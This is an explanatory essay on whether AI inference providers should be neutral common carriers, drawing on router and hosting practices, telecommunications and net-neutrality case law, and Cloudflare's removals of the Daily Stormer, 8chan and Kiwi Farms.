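# Should AI inference providers be neutral carriers of the models they serve?

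## What inference providers do, and what neutrality could mean for them

Inference means running a trained AI model to produce an output. It comes after training, in which a developer builds the model from large amounts of data. Chatbots use inference to write every reply, and coding assistants use it to suggest every line of code. An inference provider runs models on its computers and sells access to them, usually charging per token, a fragment of text often shorter than a word. Some providers made the models they serve. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, are inference providers for GPT and Claude, as Raphaelson notes in *What's an inference provider?* (2026). Many others serve models that someone else made.

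An inference provider stands between a model and its users, so it can decide who gets answers, for what purposes, and from exactly which version of the model. Telephone companies have much less discretion because, as common carriers, they must serve everyone without unreasonable discrimination. Several disputes in 2025 and 2026 were about whether inference providers should accept a similar duty or police the models they run. The answer depends largely on what a provider can see and change, and people who call for "neutrality" do not all want the same thing.

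### One request, there and back

Suppose a small firm has built an app that answers its customers' questions. For each question, the app sends a package of text containing the name of a model, the customer's message, the firm's standing instructions, and a list of tools the model may use, such as web search. The firm can read and change any of it. The package is encrypted when it crosses the internet, so the telecommunications companies that carry it cannot read it.

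Many apps send their requests to a router, a service that passes each request to one of several inference providers. One router, OpenRouter, covered more than 500 models and 80 providers in August 2026, according to Contrary Research's profile *OpenRouter*. Encryption does not stop a router from reading requests. *What the Middleman Delivers* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) explains that the router decrypts each request and then forwards it over a second encrypted connection. Before forwarding a request, the router can rewrite the instructions or choose another model, and it can edit the answer before returning it. It also controls the model name and token count that the customer receives.

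According to OpenRouter's *Provider Routing* documentation, the router chooses a host by comparing price, speed, how often each host fails or turns requests away, and whether its tool calls are well formed. It then picks at random, with the odds weighted towards the best performers. A firm that sets no preferences may not know in advance which company will receive a given message, and the default setting allows hosts that may store it.

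The request becomes readable again when it reaches the host's server. The host checks the account, may screen the message or add its own instructions, runs the model, may screen the answer, counts the tokens and sends the result back along the same path. It can keep a copy. The model's developer sees the exchange only if it runs the server or has arranged to receive the data. Fireworks AI, a host with an interest in selling direct access, warns in *Inference Providers vs. API Routers* that "a router can only bind itself", so a router's promise to delete a customer's data does not cover the host that receives the request.

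It is hard to establish how often intermediaries misuse this position. Wu and colleagues bought access to GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 through 20 of them and compared the results with the official services. Answers differed measurably at seven of the ten that undercut official prices and at two of the ten that did not, though chance could explain the gap between the groups (p = 0.07). Four returned tool calls even though the researchers had switched them off, but none did so when the team repeated the tests 11 to 18 days later. Five reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official service counted for identical requests, and the team could confirm that one of these five charged for the extra tokens. The researchers found no malicious insertions in 3,332 screened answers. They did not choose the services at random, and a different answer does not prove that a service swapped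 the model, since altered settings or added instructions can have the same effect. A customer could not have detected any of these changes from the label and the invoice.

*The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) proposes running the router inside a sealed part of the hardware that its operator cannot inspect. The operator could still schedule and bill requests but could not read, alter or redirect them. This would make it close to a telephone carrier, but it would also lose its means of spotting abuse. The host could still read everything, even with the router sealed. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) reviewed the documentation of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon as of May 2026 and found that none offered sealed inference through its ordinary model service.

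### Four kinds of provider

A provider's behavioral policy consists of its rules on what a model may output or do, its rules on what customers may use the model for, and its means of enforcing both. Developers wrote such rules early, and *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) describes those found in the terms of service of closed models and the licences of open-weight ones. How much a written rule achieves depends on the company's relationship to the model.

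A developer that serves its own closed model has the most power of any inference provider. It keeps the model's parameters (the numbers that training produces) private, so customers can reach the model only through the developer or its partners. The developer can retrain the model to refuse a request, and it can also identify, monitor and restrict customers. Anthropic collects identity documents or biometric data in defined circumstances, and its policy lets it slow, suspend or end a customer's access, according to Ansari. OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days by default.

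Cloud companies that resell closed models add their own safeguards to the developer's. Amazon Web Services (AWS) describes three layers on Bedrock, its model service: safeguards within each model, the developer's use policy, and AWS's own abuse detection. Google runs its own check for suspected child abuse images on pictures that customers send to the Claude models it hosts, separately from Anthropic's filtering. Microsoft analyses prompts and outputs for harmful content, and customers need its approval to change the filters or monitoring on the models it sells.

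A reseller may also have to enforce the developer's terms. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, AWS required customers to let it pass their prompts and the model's outputs to Anthropic, which wanted 30 days' storage and human review. InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) reported that this data had stayed inside AWS for every earlier model on Bedrock. Securosis' security commentary *AWS Destroyed the Value Proposition for Bedrock* complained that "the neutrality is gone." AWS has since changed the arrangement so that Anthropic does not receive the data. Under the current terms, set out in AWS's *Data retention*, AWS keeps the prompts and outputs for up to 30 days and may review them, because Anthropic still makes human review a condition of access.

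Independent hosts such as Together AI and Fireworks AI run open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters so that anyone with the hardware can run or change them. These hosts can offer any published model if its licence allows, and can alter the models they run. They routinely quantize models, storing each parameter with fewer bits so that the model needs less memory and costs less to run. Together AI's *The Open Source AI Stack* lists some models as FP4 or FP8, meaning four-bit or eight-bit versions, and OpenRouter lets customers filter hosts by precision. Output quality can differ between hosts of the same model.

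The last kind of company rents out bare processors. The customer installs the model and the software, so the company ordinarily sees the account, the bill and the level of activity, but not the prompts. It can still check who the customer is and cut off access to the machines. A company can be two of these kinds at once, as Together AI is, because it both rents out processor clusters and sells access to hosted models.

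| Power | Developer serving its own closed model | Cloud company reselling it | Independent host of open-weight models | Company renting out bare processors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the catalogue | Yes | Yes, where the developer agrees | Yes, from all published models | No, the customer brings the model |
| Vet customers | Yes | Yes, sometimes at the developer's demand | Yes | Yes |
| Add instructions or filters | Yes | Yes, on top of the developer's | Yes | Not ordinarily |
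| Log and review requests | Yes | Yes, within its contracts | Yes | Not ordinarily |
| Alter the model | Yes, including retraining | Only as the developer permits | Yes | No |
| Suspend an account | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

### Three meanings of neutrality

Neutrality about customers means serving every similarly placed customer on the same terms. A provider violates it if its own coding assistant gets quick answers while a rival's assistant waits in a queue for the same model. In *The Inference Bottleneck*, Besanson and Celani (2026) argue that a provider that also sells applications can hurt competitors through delays and refused requests without changing its prices. They propose audits that hold region, load and service tier constant and flag lasting gaps, such as a difference of more than 15% in the delays of the slowest requests over a week. The duty would apply only to providers that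 other businesses both depend on and compete with. Ramzanali and Wheeler (2026), in *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners*, would likewise bar unjust discrimination in price, speed or quality. *AI Neutrality* (2026), a Vanderbilt University report, takes as its model the net neutrality rules that forbid internet access providers from blocking, slowing or favouring lawful traffic.

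Neutrality about uses means serving every lawful use without judging it. Distillation, the training of a new model on the outputs of an existing one, is a good test because developers have an obvious commercial reason to forbid it. The blogger vrypan (2026) argues in *LLMs should be common carriers* that a customer who has paid for outputs should be free to distil from them, just as a telephone company may not stop its customers from building a competing service over its lines. A host that is neutral about uses would still refuse to produce child sexual abuse material, because it is illegal.

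Faithful serving means running a model as its developer released it, apart from changes the host discloses. A host breaks this rule if it advertises a model at full precision but runs a four-bit copy. It can still serve the four-bit copy if it labels it as one, and it can add a content filter if it tells its customers.

A provider can easily be neutral in one of these senses and not in another. One that bans distillation for everyone, including its own staff, is neutral about customers but not about uses. A discount host may accept any lawful job but compress the model without telling customers. A developer may serve its model exactly as released but put a competitor's requests in a slower queue.

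The launch terms of Fable 5 show how faithful serving, neutrality about uses and neutrality about customers can differ in practice. AWS announced that an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.8, would answer harmful prompts about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and health, at the lower Opus price. Anthropic had designed the swap and AWS disclosed it, so AWS was serving the model faithfully. But AWS was not neutral about uses, since a prompt can look dangerous without being unlawful. It is harder to say whether AWS was neutral about customers. A small group of vetted customers could get Claude Mythos 5, the same model without those limits, and whether that was fair depends on whether the vetting tracked a real difference between buyers.

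### Why open weights make the choice matter more

When a reseller of a closed model declines to judge its customers, the developer's rules still apply. Anthropic, for example, can train Claude to refuse requests, require human review as a condition of access, or withdraw the model. The developer of an open-weight model gives up that control when it releases the weights. In a July 2026 statement by its chief executive, Dario Amodei, Anthropic described such models as very difficult to guard or monitor and impossible to recall. Supporters of open weights accept much of this. NVIDIA's open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which Meta and Microsoft also signed, grants that released weights are beyond the developer's control and that modified versions are hard to trace. Licence terms do little to restore that control. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) points to the alleged military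 use of Meta's models, a use that Meta's licence prohibited.

Safeguards inside an open-weight model are fragile too, because anyone can fine-tune the model (train it further on new examples) until it stops refusing. Ansari observes that fine-tuning defeats controls within the model but can leave outside controls intact, such as a host's separate filter or account checks. The host's behavioral policy may therefore be the only one that still works for a hosted open-weight model. Hosts do not always make up for these lost safeguards. According to *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, AWS stores suspicious traffic to OpenAI's closed models for up to 30 days but exempts OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models.

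However, a strict host can control only what runs on its own machines. A customer it turns away can try a laxer host or run the weights privately, where, as Ansari notes, there is no shared monitoring. The refusal achieves more when these alternatives are harder to use. A small model can run on a laptop, but the largest need clusters of processors that few individuals can afford.

### The two positions

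Supporters of neutral carriage argue that inference is becoming basic infrastructure, and that providers should compete on quality, speed and price but have no say over what customers lawfully do. vrypan makes this case most plainly, and in return would let providers charge whatever customers will pay. If a few companies serve most of the capable models and all refuse the same lawful activity, they have banned it in practice without any vote or hearing. The signatories of the open-weights letter share the worry about concentrating critical technology in a handful of providers. Enforcing usage rules also reduces customers' privacy, because a provider looking for forbidden uses has to examine permitted ones as well.

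Those who want providers to enforce rules answer that a telephone company carries words its customers wrote, whereas an inference provider's machines compose the answer. According to Ansari's summary, Heim and colleagues see companies that supply computing power as record-keepers, verifiers and enforcers for AI regulation. These companies can notice things that no single exchange would reveal, which is the reason AWS gave for Anthropic's 30-day storage rule. Supporters can accept that the controls won't stop everyone. Ansari assessed twenty monitoring, verification and enforcement mechanisms, and rated thirteen as adequate against a user with few resources and three against a user with the resources of a state. To be fair to everyone else, a common carrier for AI would give up much of the protection against users with few resources, who are far more numerous than those with the resources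 of a state.

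## Telegraph, telephone and broadband: what the law asks of a common carrier

Common carriers have more freedom to refuse business than the telephone comparison suggests. A ferry may turn away passengers when it is full, and in 1987 a court let an American telephone company refuse to carry lawful recordings because they were pornographic. Courts and legislatures have also used several tests to decide who has a duty to serve, and an inference provider can meet one but not another.

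### From inns to telephones

The duty to serve is older than any communications network. English common law held innkeepers liable for turning away a traveller who could pay when the inn had room, and it placed similar duties on ferrymen and on carriers who hauled goods for the public. One explanation is need, since a traveller at nightfall, or at a river with a single ferry, cannot shop around. Another is that a business accepts a heavier burden in exchange for inviting the whole public to trust it. The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, gave the second explanation in a 1976 decision, *National Ass'n of Regulatory Utility Commissioners v. Federal Communications Commission*, noting that Congress had regulated trucking in 1935 although nobody had anything close to a monopoly on it. Competition among inference providers would therefore weaken the case for imposing the duty on them if it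 rests on need, but not if it rests on this bargain with the public.

American legislatures extended the duty to new technologies. When Congress subsidised a telegraph line to the Pacific in 1860, it required the operators to send private messages impartially and in the order they arrived. The Interstate Commerce Act of 1887 put railways under a federal regulator, the Interstate Commerce Commission (ICC), and Congress added interstate telegraph and telephone companies in 1910. The Communications Act of 1934 moved regulation of telegraph and telephone companies to a new agency, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC). Title II of that Act requires common carriers in communications to charge just, reasonable and non-discriminatory rates and to connect with other carriers, among other duties.

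A telephone company can treat every caller alike and still shut out its competitors. Before its breakup in the 1980s, AT&T's Bell System controlled more than 85% of local telephone service in the United States and 82% of the equipment market, and it forbade customers to attach other companies' devices to its lines. Lawrence's *Can Telecommunications Regulation Inform Emerging Regulatory Approaches To Generative AI?* recounts how the FCC began to lift that ban with its 1968 *Carterfone* decision. The number of equipment makers nearly doubled between 1967 and 1972, and the fax machine, the answering machine and the computer modem followed. Lawrence, who wrote as policy director of the US Justice Department's antitrust division, thinks large AI developers could hold back application makers in a similar way, through app stores and restrictive licences.

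### Who counts as a common carrier

The 1976 case concerned companies that planned to sell radio dispatch services to users such as van fleets. The FCC had decided that these companies were not common carriers, and an association of state regulators challenged the decision. The court asked whether such a company "undertakes to carry for all people indifferently". A company can pass this test even if its service is useful to only a small part of the public. It can also turn away business when it is full, or business of a type it does not normally accept. But a company that decides customer by customer whether to deal, and on what terms, is a private carrier.

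No law required the dispatch companies to serve everyone, so the court considered how they would probably behave. It expected them to sign up a stable group of customers on fairly long contracts and to choose new ones partly for their compatibility with existing users. It therefore agreed with the FCC that the companies were not common carriers. It also rejected the idea that the agency could grant or withhold that status to suit its policy goals, because the status depends on what a company does.

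By this test, many inference providers look like common carriers. A host that posts a price per token and sells to anyone with a payment card is offering its service to the public. Its acceptable use policy does not clearly change that, since the policy may only describe the type of business the host normally accepts. But when Anthropic picks which customers may use Claude Mythos 5, it makes the kind of case-by-case decision that marks a private carrier. A company that leases processors to a few large customers on long contracts closely resembles the dispatch operators.

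A test based on practice lets a provider escape the duty by closing its sign-up page and approving each customer individually. This would probably hurt small customers most.

In a companion case the same year, the D.C. Circuit added that a communications carrier's customers must be sending messages they have designed or chosen themselves. A prompt meets this requirement, but the model's answer does not.

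### What carriers may refuse

Carlin Communications sold sexually explicit recordings by telephone. In early 1985 Mountain Bell, a regional telephone company, began carrying them on its 976 service, which also offered sports results and weather reports. Mountain Bell billed the callers, kept a share and passed the rest to Carlin. School officials and newspapers in Arizona complained, and in May a deputy county attorney threatened to prosecute Mountain Bell under a state law against distributing such material to minors. The company cut Carlin off within a week and soon adopted a policy of refusing all "adult entertainment" on 976, including recordings that broke no law.

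A trial judge ordered Mountain Bell to restore the service, but the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, reversed him by two votes to one. In *Carlin Communications, Inc. v. the Mountain States Telephone and Telegraph Company*, Judge Sneed (1987) reasoned that a utility's duty not to discriminate still allows reasonable business distinctions. Mountain Bell applied its rule to every adult service, it risked prosecution if a recording turned out to be obscene, and its policy went further than state law but served the state's aim of protecting minors. Sneed also doubted that the traditional duty fitted the 976 service. More than 7,900 callers could listen to one recording at once, so he thought the company resembled "a small radio station" more than a common carrier. He added that Arizona could open the service to every speaker, but the court would not read such a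 rule into ordinary utility law.

The judges held that the original disconnection was unconstitutional because the state, through the county attorney, had coerced it before any court had finally found the recordings obscene. Mountain Bell could choose to refuse Carlin, but Arizona could not force it to. Judge Canby, who dissented, pointed out that nobody had withdrawn the county attorney's threat when Mountain Bell adopted its supposedly independent policy about ten days later. This is a serious objection, since an outsider can rarely tell whether a company under official pressure would have made the same choice without it.

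Two years later the Supreme Court ruled that the government could ban obscene telephone messages but not messages that were only indecent, as MTSU's *Sable Communications of California v. Federal Communications Commission* explains. So a telephone company could refuse to carry recordings that Congress could not ban.

Sneed's argument about reasonable distinctions applies well to inference. A host that bars sexual content for everyone treats all its customers alike, and may face legal liability of its own. His comparison with a radio station is a poor fit because a model ordinarily writes a separate answer for each user, which is closer to a private call than to a recording for thousands.

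Railways had less freedom with nuclear waste. In the 1970s, twenty-two eastern railway companies left spent reactor fuel and low-level waste out of their published rates, although they carried both under private contracts. A federal energy agency and several electricity companies complained, and the ICC ordered the railways to publish rates like those for other goods. The railways replied that they had never offered to carry nuclear material for the public. Judge Peck (1979), in *The Akron, Canton & Youngstown Railroad Company v. the Interstate Commerce Commission*, accepted that carriers could once choose their goods this way. But Congress had since made railways common carriers by statute, and he wrote that "public needs must shape the boundaries of these duties." Railways had received large government loans and had carried this material for years. The ICC had also found that moving it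 by truck would take more shipments, which would mean more accidents and radiation exposure.

The railways even cited their own "lamentably poor" safety records as a reason to excuse them from carrying the cargo. They wanted contracts that let them withdraw at will, limited their liability and required short, slow trains on special routes. If a shipment met the rules of the Department of Transportation and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the ICC would not hear the argument that it was too dangerous to carry. A railway that thought those rules too weak could tell the two agencies so, though none of the twenty-two had. It could also ask the ICC to approve a stricter practice, such as special trains, but it had to show that the practice was just and reasonable.

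Mountain Bell could therefore act on its own judgment and defend it afterwards, whereas a railway had to persuade a regulator before imposing extra conditions. The railway arrangement was tolerable because specialist agencies had already written rules on packing, labelling and routing. A similar arrangement for AI might require a host to answer a biology question that met official standards, even if the host thought it too risky, but let the host apply for permission to add monitoring. Somebody would have to write those standards first, which would be harder than it was for nuclear waste, because an inspector can check a sealed cask before the train leaves, while the danger of a prompt may depend on an answer the model has not yet written. If lawmakers imposed the duty to serve before the standards existed, providers could no longer use their own judgment and would have no official rules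 to apply instead.

### Net neutrality and the two kinds of service

The legal scholar Tim Wu adapted the duty to serve to broadband in *Network Neutrality, Broadband Discrimination* (2003), which made the term "network neutrality" familiar. At the time, cable and telephone companies restricted what customers could do with a home connection, for example by forbidding them to run a server. Wu proposed that an internet access provider should be free to manage its network, for example by limiting how much capacity each customer used, but should not single out particular applications unless they harmed the network or other users. He wanted new applications to succeed or fail on their merits, without needing a network owner's approval.

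The FCC's power to impose such a rule depended on two definitions that Congress added to the Communications Act in 1996. A telecommunications service carries information of the user's choosing between points the user specifies, "without change in the form or content". An information service offers a capability for "generating, acquiring, storing, transforming, processing" or retrieving information through telecommunications. Only the provider of a telecommunications service is a common carrier. In 2014 the D.C. Circuit struck down net neutrality rules the FCC had tried to impose without classifying broadband as telecommunications, so the agency's later attempts depended on how it classified broadband. Its position changed with the party in the White House until the Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court based in Cincinnati, ruled in *In re MCP No. 185* (2025).

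| Year | Decision | Class of broadband | Effect on net neutrality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2002 | FCC ruling on cable internet | Information service | No common-carrier duties |
| 2015 | FCC's Open Internet Order | Telecommunications service | Rules in force |
| 2018 | FCC's Restoring Internet Freedom Order | Information service | Rules repealed |
| 2024 | FCC's Safeguarding Order | Telecommunications service | Rules revived, but a court suspended them |
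| 2025 | Sixth Circuit ruling | Information service | Rules struck down |

The D.C. Circuit had upheld both the 2015 and 2018 orders, though they contradicted each other, because the *Chevron* doctrine required courts to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. The Supreme Court overturned that doctrine in June 2024, so the Sixth Circuit could adopt the reading it considered best. It held that a company can provide an information service without processing any information itself, as long as it offers customers the capability. Broadband, at the very least, lets customers retrieve information that others have stored.

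The FCC objected that this reasoning would make the telephone an information service too. The Sixth Circuit answered that a caller hears what another person is saying and does not retrieve stored data. The distinction is less tidy than the judges suggested, because broadband also carries live conversations. Their ruling still stands. In March 2025 the full court refused to rehear the case, and that August, according to Law360's *In re: MCP No. 185 Open Internet Rule*, the public interest groups that supported the rules announced that they would not take the case to the Supreme Court.

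California passed its own net neutrality law in 2018. The Ninth Circuit upheld it in 2022, ruling that the FCC could not override state rules in a field where it had given up its own authority. Van Schewick (2026), in *California Is Being Asked to Give Up 14 Years of Broadband Protections*, credits the law with stopping AT&T and Verizon from exempting their own video apps from customers' data limits, which had put rival apps at a disadvantage. The companies ended the practice when the law became enforceable. Van Schewick is a leading advocate of net neutrality, but she is reporting a concrete change in what the companies did.

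A condition on federal funding now threatens the law. In August 2026 the federal government awarded California $1.42 billion to extend broadband, on condition that the state not enforce its net neutrality, affordability and public-safety rules for fourteen years against any provider that received some of the money. The condition covers everything these providers sell in the state, including mobile service. About 69% of the money would go to five national companies, so van Schewick calculates that the condition would shield three of the four major home internet providers and two of the three major mobile carriers from those rules.

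California accepted the federal broadband money on 3 November 2026 but disputed the terms (Johnson, 2026, *California accepts big broadband money from Trump*). The state told the federal agency that it did not believe it had to stop enforcing its laws (Law360, *Calif. OK With Broadband Rules, But Not Net Neutrality Limits*). Consumer advocates had urged California to refuse the money because they feared the conditions would in effect nullify the state's net neutrality law (Neenan, 2026, *California Accepts BEAD Funding, But Disputes Trump White House Conditions*).

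This history suggests that a state could try to legislate for inference providers without waiting for the FCC. It also suggests how a federal government that disliked the result might respond, even without a new statute. The European Union's open internet rules are a steadier precedent. Ten years after they were adopted, Brookings' *From open internet to open intelligence* (2026) calls for extending their principles to data, computing power and models.

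### Curated services and editorial choice

Even while the federal rules were in force, an internet provider could choose to be selective. When the D.C. Circuit declined in 2017 to rehear the challenge to the 2015 order, Judge Sri Srinivasan wrote that the rules applied only to companies that offered access to all or substantially all of the internet. A company could sell a filtered service, such as a selection of sites suitable for children, and fall outside the rules if it made the filtering clear to customers. It could not advertise the whole internet and then block the parts it disliked. Judge Brett Kavanaugh, now on the Supreme Court, dissented, arguing that the First Amendment protected an internet provider's choice of what to carry unless the government could show that the provider had market power.

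Under Srinivasan's reading, neutrality is largely a matter of keeping a promise. An inference provider with a clear, published behavioral policy would count as a curated service, while a host that advertised unrestricted access and then quietly dropped lawful customers would not. This protects customers from unannounced restrictions, but not from a restriction that every capable provider openly announces.

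In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court considered challenges to Texas and Florida laws that limited how large social media platforms could moderate posts. It sent both cases back because the lower courts had not considered everything the laws covered. But the majority explained that a platform engages in expression when it selects, ranks and labels other people's posts for its main feed, and that a state may not interfere merely to produce a balance of views it prefers. The majority suggested that delivering direct messages might be different, and it did not decide whether feeds that respond only to users' behaviour are also expression. In a separate opinion, Justice Amy Coney Barrett wondered whether a company still expresses its own view if it leaves the judgment to an AI tool.

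A developer that writes down principles and trains its model to follow them has a good First Amendment argument under *Moody*. If its model declines to write racist jokes, that reflects a decision by people at the company, even though nobody chose the words of a particular refusal. A company that merely hosts another developer's open-weight model has a weaker argument for protecting the model's answers, although it might claim that its choice of catalogue is expressive, as a bookshop's is. The First Amendment therefore seems a bigger obstacle to requiring neutrality about uses than neutrality about customers. A law against putting a competitor's requests in a slower queue doesn't regulate content, while a law requiring every lawful answer could force a developer to produce text that it had trained its model not to write.

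### When the machine writes the message

One objection to treating inference providers as common carriers is that they compose answers, whereas telephone networks are what Lawrence calls "passive pipes". The objection succeeds under the Communications Act, because a customer who sends a question and gets back an essay has not received the same information in the same form. Even in its 2024 order, which extended common carriage as far as the agency ever has, the FCC listed cloud computing and machine learning among the functions of information services. The Sixth Circuit quoted the list and remarked that everyone agreed with it. Both sides of the broadband dispute would therefore have kept inference out of Title II.

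Leaving messages unaltered would not be enough to make a company a common carrier, either. A sealed router like the one described earlier could not read or alter a request, but it would let customers retrieve answers from a host's computers. Under the 2025 ruling, that kind of capability makes broadband an information service.

The duty to serve never depended on carrying things unchanged. An innkeeper cooked the dinner, but he still had to serve the next traveller who could pay, because he kept a house open to the public. The requirement of unchanged transmission comes from communications law, and a legislature that wanted equal treatment of AI customers could base it on the older duty to serve instead. Congress did not need the railways' consent to make them common carriers, and Peck held that they could not avoid the status by labelling their contracts private.

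The objection is also much weaker against some providers than others. A developer that serves its own closed model has shaped the answer through training, so the answer is partly its own work. An independent host's customer chooses the model and writes the prompt, and would get much the same kind of answer from another host running the same weights with the same settings. The host contributes the computation and, unless it adds filters or instructions, very little of the content. A company that only rents out processors is even further removed from the content, because the customer also supplies the model. Of the three, it treats content most like a telephone company does, even if its long individual contracts would make it a private carrier under the 1976 test.

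In *Zuckerberg's AI Manifesto Lost it at Compute*, Goodman (2026) argues for considering non-discrimination and common-carrier duties for computing power and the cloud services that control access to it. She draws on the political scientist Ithiel de Sola Pool, who wrote in 1984 that freedom for those who publish over a network may require common carriage in the underlying infrastructure. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle reportedly own more than 70% of the world's AI computing power, so their refusal to provide it could matter more than a refusal by one of many hosts.

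This reply makes a good case for equal terms between customers, but a weaker one for serving every lawful use. An innkeeper had no duty to serve guests who were drunk or violent. Telephone companies can be indifferent to what callers say partly because the law rarely holds them liable for it, and partly because the police deal with crimes planned over the line. Lawrence notes that the three main American mobile operators together receive thousands of requests a day from law enforcement. That system works tolerably well when callers already know how to commit a crime and use the telephone to arrange it. But a capable model may supply knowledge that a would-be criminal lacks, and the host's machines will have supplied it before the police ask for the records.

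## Cloudflare and the Daily Stormer, 8chan and Kiwi Farms

For years Cloudflare tried to behave like a common carrier, though no law made it one. It protected almost any website from cyberattack, and its managers argued that a company in its position should not judge what its customers published. But it dropped the Daily Stormer in 2017, 8chan in 2019 and Kiwi Farms in 2022. Each time it said publicly that it was uneasy about having the power to do so.

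### Why a hated website needs protection

Cloudflare runs a content delivery network (CDN), which keeps copies of a website's pages on servers around the world so that they load quickly. These servers also sit between visitors and the website's own server. In a distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attack, someone directs traffic from many computers at a site until real visitors cannot get through. Cloudflare's network can absorb the attack traffic and pass on genuine requests. It also hides the address of the website's own server, so attackers cannot easily bypass Cloudflare.

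A teenager with $10 can hire a service that knocks a website offline, according to *No Easy Way Out* (Vu, Hutchings and Anderson, 2023). Only a very large network can reliably withstand the biggest attacks, so a site that makes enemies depends on one of a few companies for protection. Matthew Prince, Cloudflare's chief executive, made this point in *Why We Terminated Daily Stormer*, recalling that the first requests to drop the site came from hackers who wanted Cloudflare to "get out of the way" so they could attack it. When Cloudflare drops a customer, the site's content stays where it was, but the site becomes much easier to take down illegally.

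### Two removals and a promise

Cloudflare, GoDaddy, Google and other companies dropped the Daily Stormer, a neo-Nazi website, in August 2017, after the Unite the Right rally in Virginia. Matthew Prince, Cloudflare's chief executive, wrote that the tipping point for his company was a claim by the site's operators that Cloudflare secretly supported their ideology. In an email to staff quoted by Gizmodo, he said that he had woken up in a bad mood and decided that someone should not be allowed on the internet, and added, "No one should have that power."

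Prince argued in his blog post that due process mattered more here than freedom of speech. He wrote that customers should know the rules of a system before they take part in it, and that decisions should be public and not arbitrary. The Daily Stormer's removal failed that test because Cloudflare's terms let it drop anyone at its sole discretion, which gave customers no real rule to follow. Prince also expected the decision to make it harder for Cloudflare to resist governments. Since 2013 the company had published a statement that it had never removed a customer because of political pressure, and he said it would now have to debate whether to keep that statement.

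In August 2019 a gunman killed at least 20 people at a Walmart in El Paso, Texas, apparently after posting a manifesto on 8chan, a largely unmoderated message board. The attackers in Christchurch, New Zealand, and Poway, California, had used the board similarly. Cloudflare announced that it would end its service to 8chan at midnight, as Savov (2019) reported in *‘Cesspool of Hate’*. In *Terminating Service for 8Chan*, Prince conceded that the board might not have broken the letter of the law, but he refused to serve platforms that had directly inspired tragedies and were "lawless by design". Cloudflare could at least apply this standard to other sites, which made it much closer to a rule than the bad mood Prince had cited when dropping the Daily Stormer. He still denied that his company had the political legitimacy to decide what content was good or bad. He also expected 8chan to come back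 online, as the Daily Stormer had quickly done through a competitor that advertised its refusal to respond to legal process.

On 31 August 2022 Prince and Alissa Starzak, Cloudflare's head of public policy, tried to settle the matter in *Cloudflare's abuse policies & approach*. They distinguished services by how close Cloudflare was to the content. Where Cloudflare stored the content itself, it could remove illegal material and material it considered harmful, such as sensitive personal information. Where it only shielded a site that another company hosted, it would cut off sanctioned customers and content illegal in the United States, and it would restrict content in a country if a court there ordered it. Otherwise it would not drop a site for what it published. Cloudflare was even less willing to restrict basic services such as the domain name system, which translates website names into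 network addresses, because restrictions there usually take effect worldwide and the strictest country's law would end up governing everyone.

The post compared the security service to a fire department, which responds to fires regardless of the homeowner's character, and to a telephone company, which does not disconnect customers for saying bigoted things. The telephone comparison is weaker than it looks, because Mountain Bell dropped a customer over lawful recordings, and because a public website is more like a recording that thousands can hear than a private call.

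Prince and Starzak's better argument was based on what happened after the first two removals, of the Daily Stormer and 8chan. They wrote that after each one, authoritarian governments made many more attempts to get Cloudflare to stop protecting human rights organisations, often quoting the company's own justifications back to it. They concluded that Cloudflare should not have the power it had used against the two sites.

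### Three days later

The policy appeared during a campaign against Kiwi Farms, a forum whose members tracked and harassed people, especially trans people. On 5 August 2022 a member had sent the police in London, Ontario, a false report that Clara Sorrenti, a trans activist, had committed murders and was planning more. This tactic, known as swatting, aims to bring armed police to the victim's door. Other members then published Sorrenti's personal details and threatened her. She responded on 22 August with a Twitter campaign that urged Cloudflare and other companies to drop the forum.

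Cloudflare blocked Kiwi Farms on 3 September 2022, three days after promising not to block sites in this way. Its *Blocking Kiwifarms* (2022) cited "an unprecedented emergency and immediate threat to human life". Threats on the forum had escalated over 48 hours, and the company had alerted police in several jurisdictions but judged that they were moving too slowly. Cloudflare said that the pressure campaign was not the direct reason for the block, but also that the campaign had made the forum's users more aggressive, so the pressure was at least an indirect cause. The company said that its policy of 31 August still stood and warned against treating the block as a precedent. It added that it should have waited for legal process before acting against the Daily Stormer and 8chan.

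An imminent threat to life is the most defensible of the three reasons because a company can write it down in advance, apply it to any customer and explain it to people who disagree about free speech. But Cloudflare had not done the first of these. Initial Charge (2022) quoted a statement from the forum's operator, who complained that he had received only a vague suspension notice and had heard nothing from the police. It also asked whether Cloudflare would restore the service if the forum removed illegal content and cooperated with the police, which the announcement had left open. Cloudflare acknowledged part of the problem, saying that infrastructure companies needed a fast way to work with legal authorities in an emergency and that none existed.

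### What the removal achieved

Vu and colleagues had been collecting Kiwi Farms' public posts for years, so they could measure what happened after Cloudflare blocked the forum. Their data covered 10.1 million posts by about 59,200 users between January 2013 and the end of 2022. They added messages from the forum's Telegram channels, estimates of visits to its six web addresses, and posts from its main rival, Lolcow Farm. They then compared the days before and after the block, using data from July to December 2022.

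Cloudflare's withdrawal had fairly little effect on Kiwi Farms by itself. Activity dropped by around 20%, but the forum stayed online at a Russian address behind a Russian security company, DDoS-Guard. Serious disruption began when DDoS-Guard also withdrew on 5 September, and by 18 September every address had failed. The forum returned on 27 September, 24 days after Cloudflare's block. On 23 October Zayo, one of about fifteen companies that run the internet's backbone, stopped carrying its traffic. This kept the forum offline until 30 October, after which it was mostly stable.

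By the end of the year, the forum's posts, active users and visits had fallen by roughly half. The researchers reported a Cliff's delta of −0.89 for daily posts, on a scale from −1 to 1. This means that a random day after the block would have fewer posts than a random day before it about 19 times out of 20. Lolcow Farm showed no significant change, which suggests that such forums were not in general decline.

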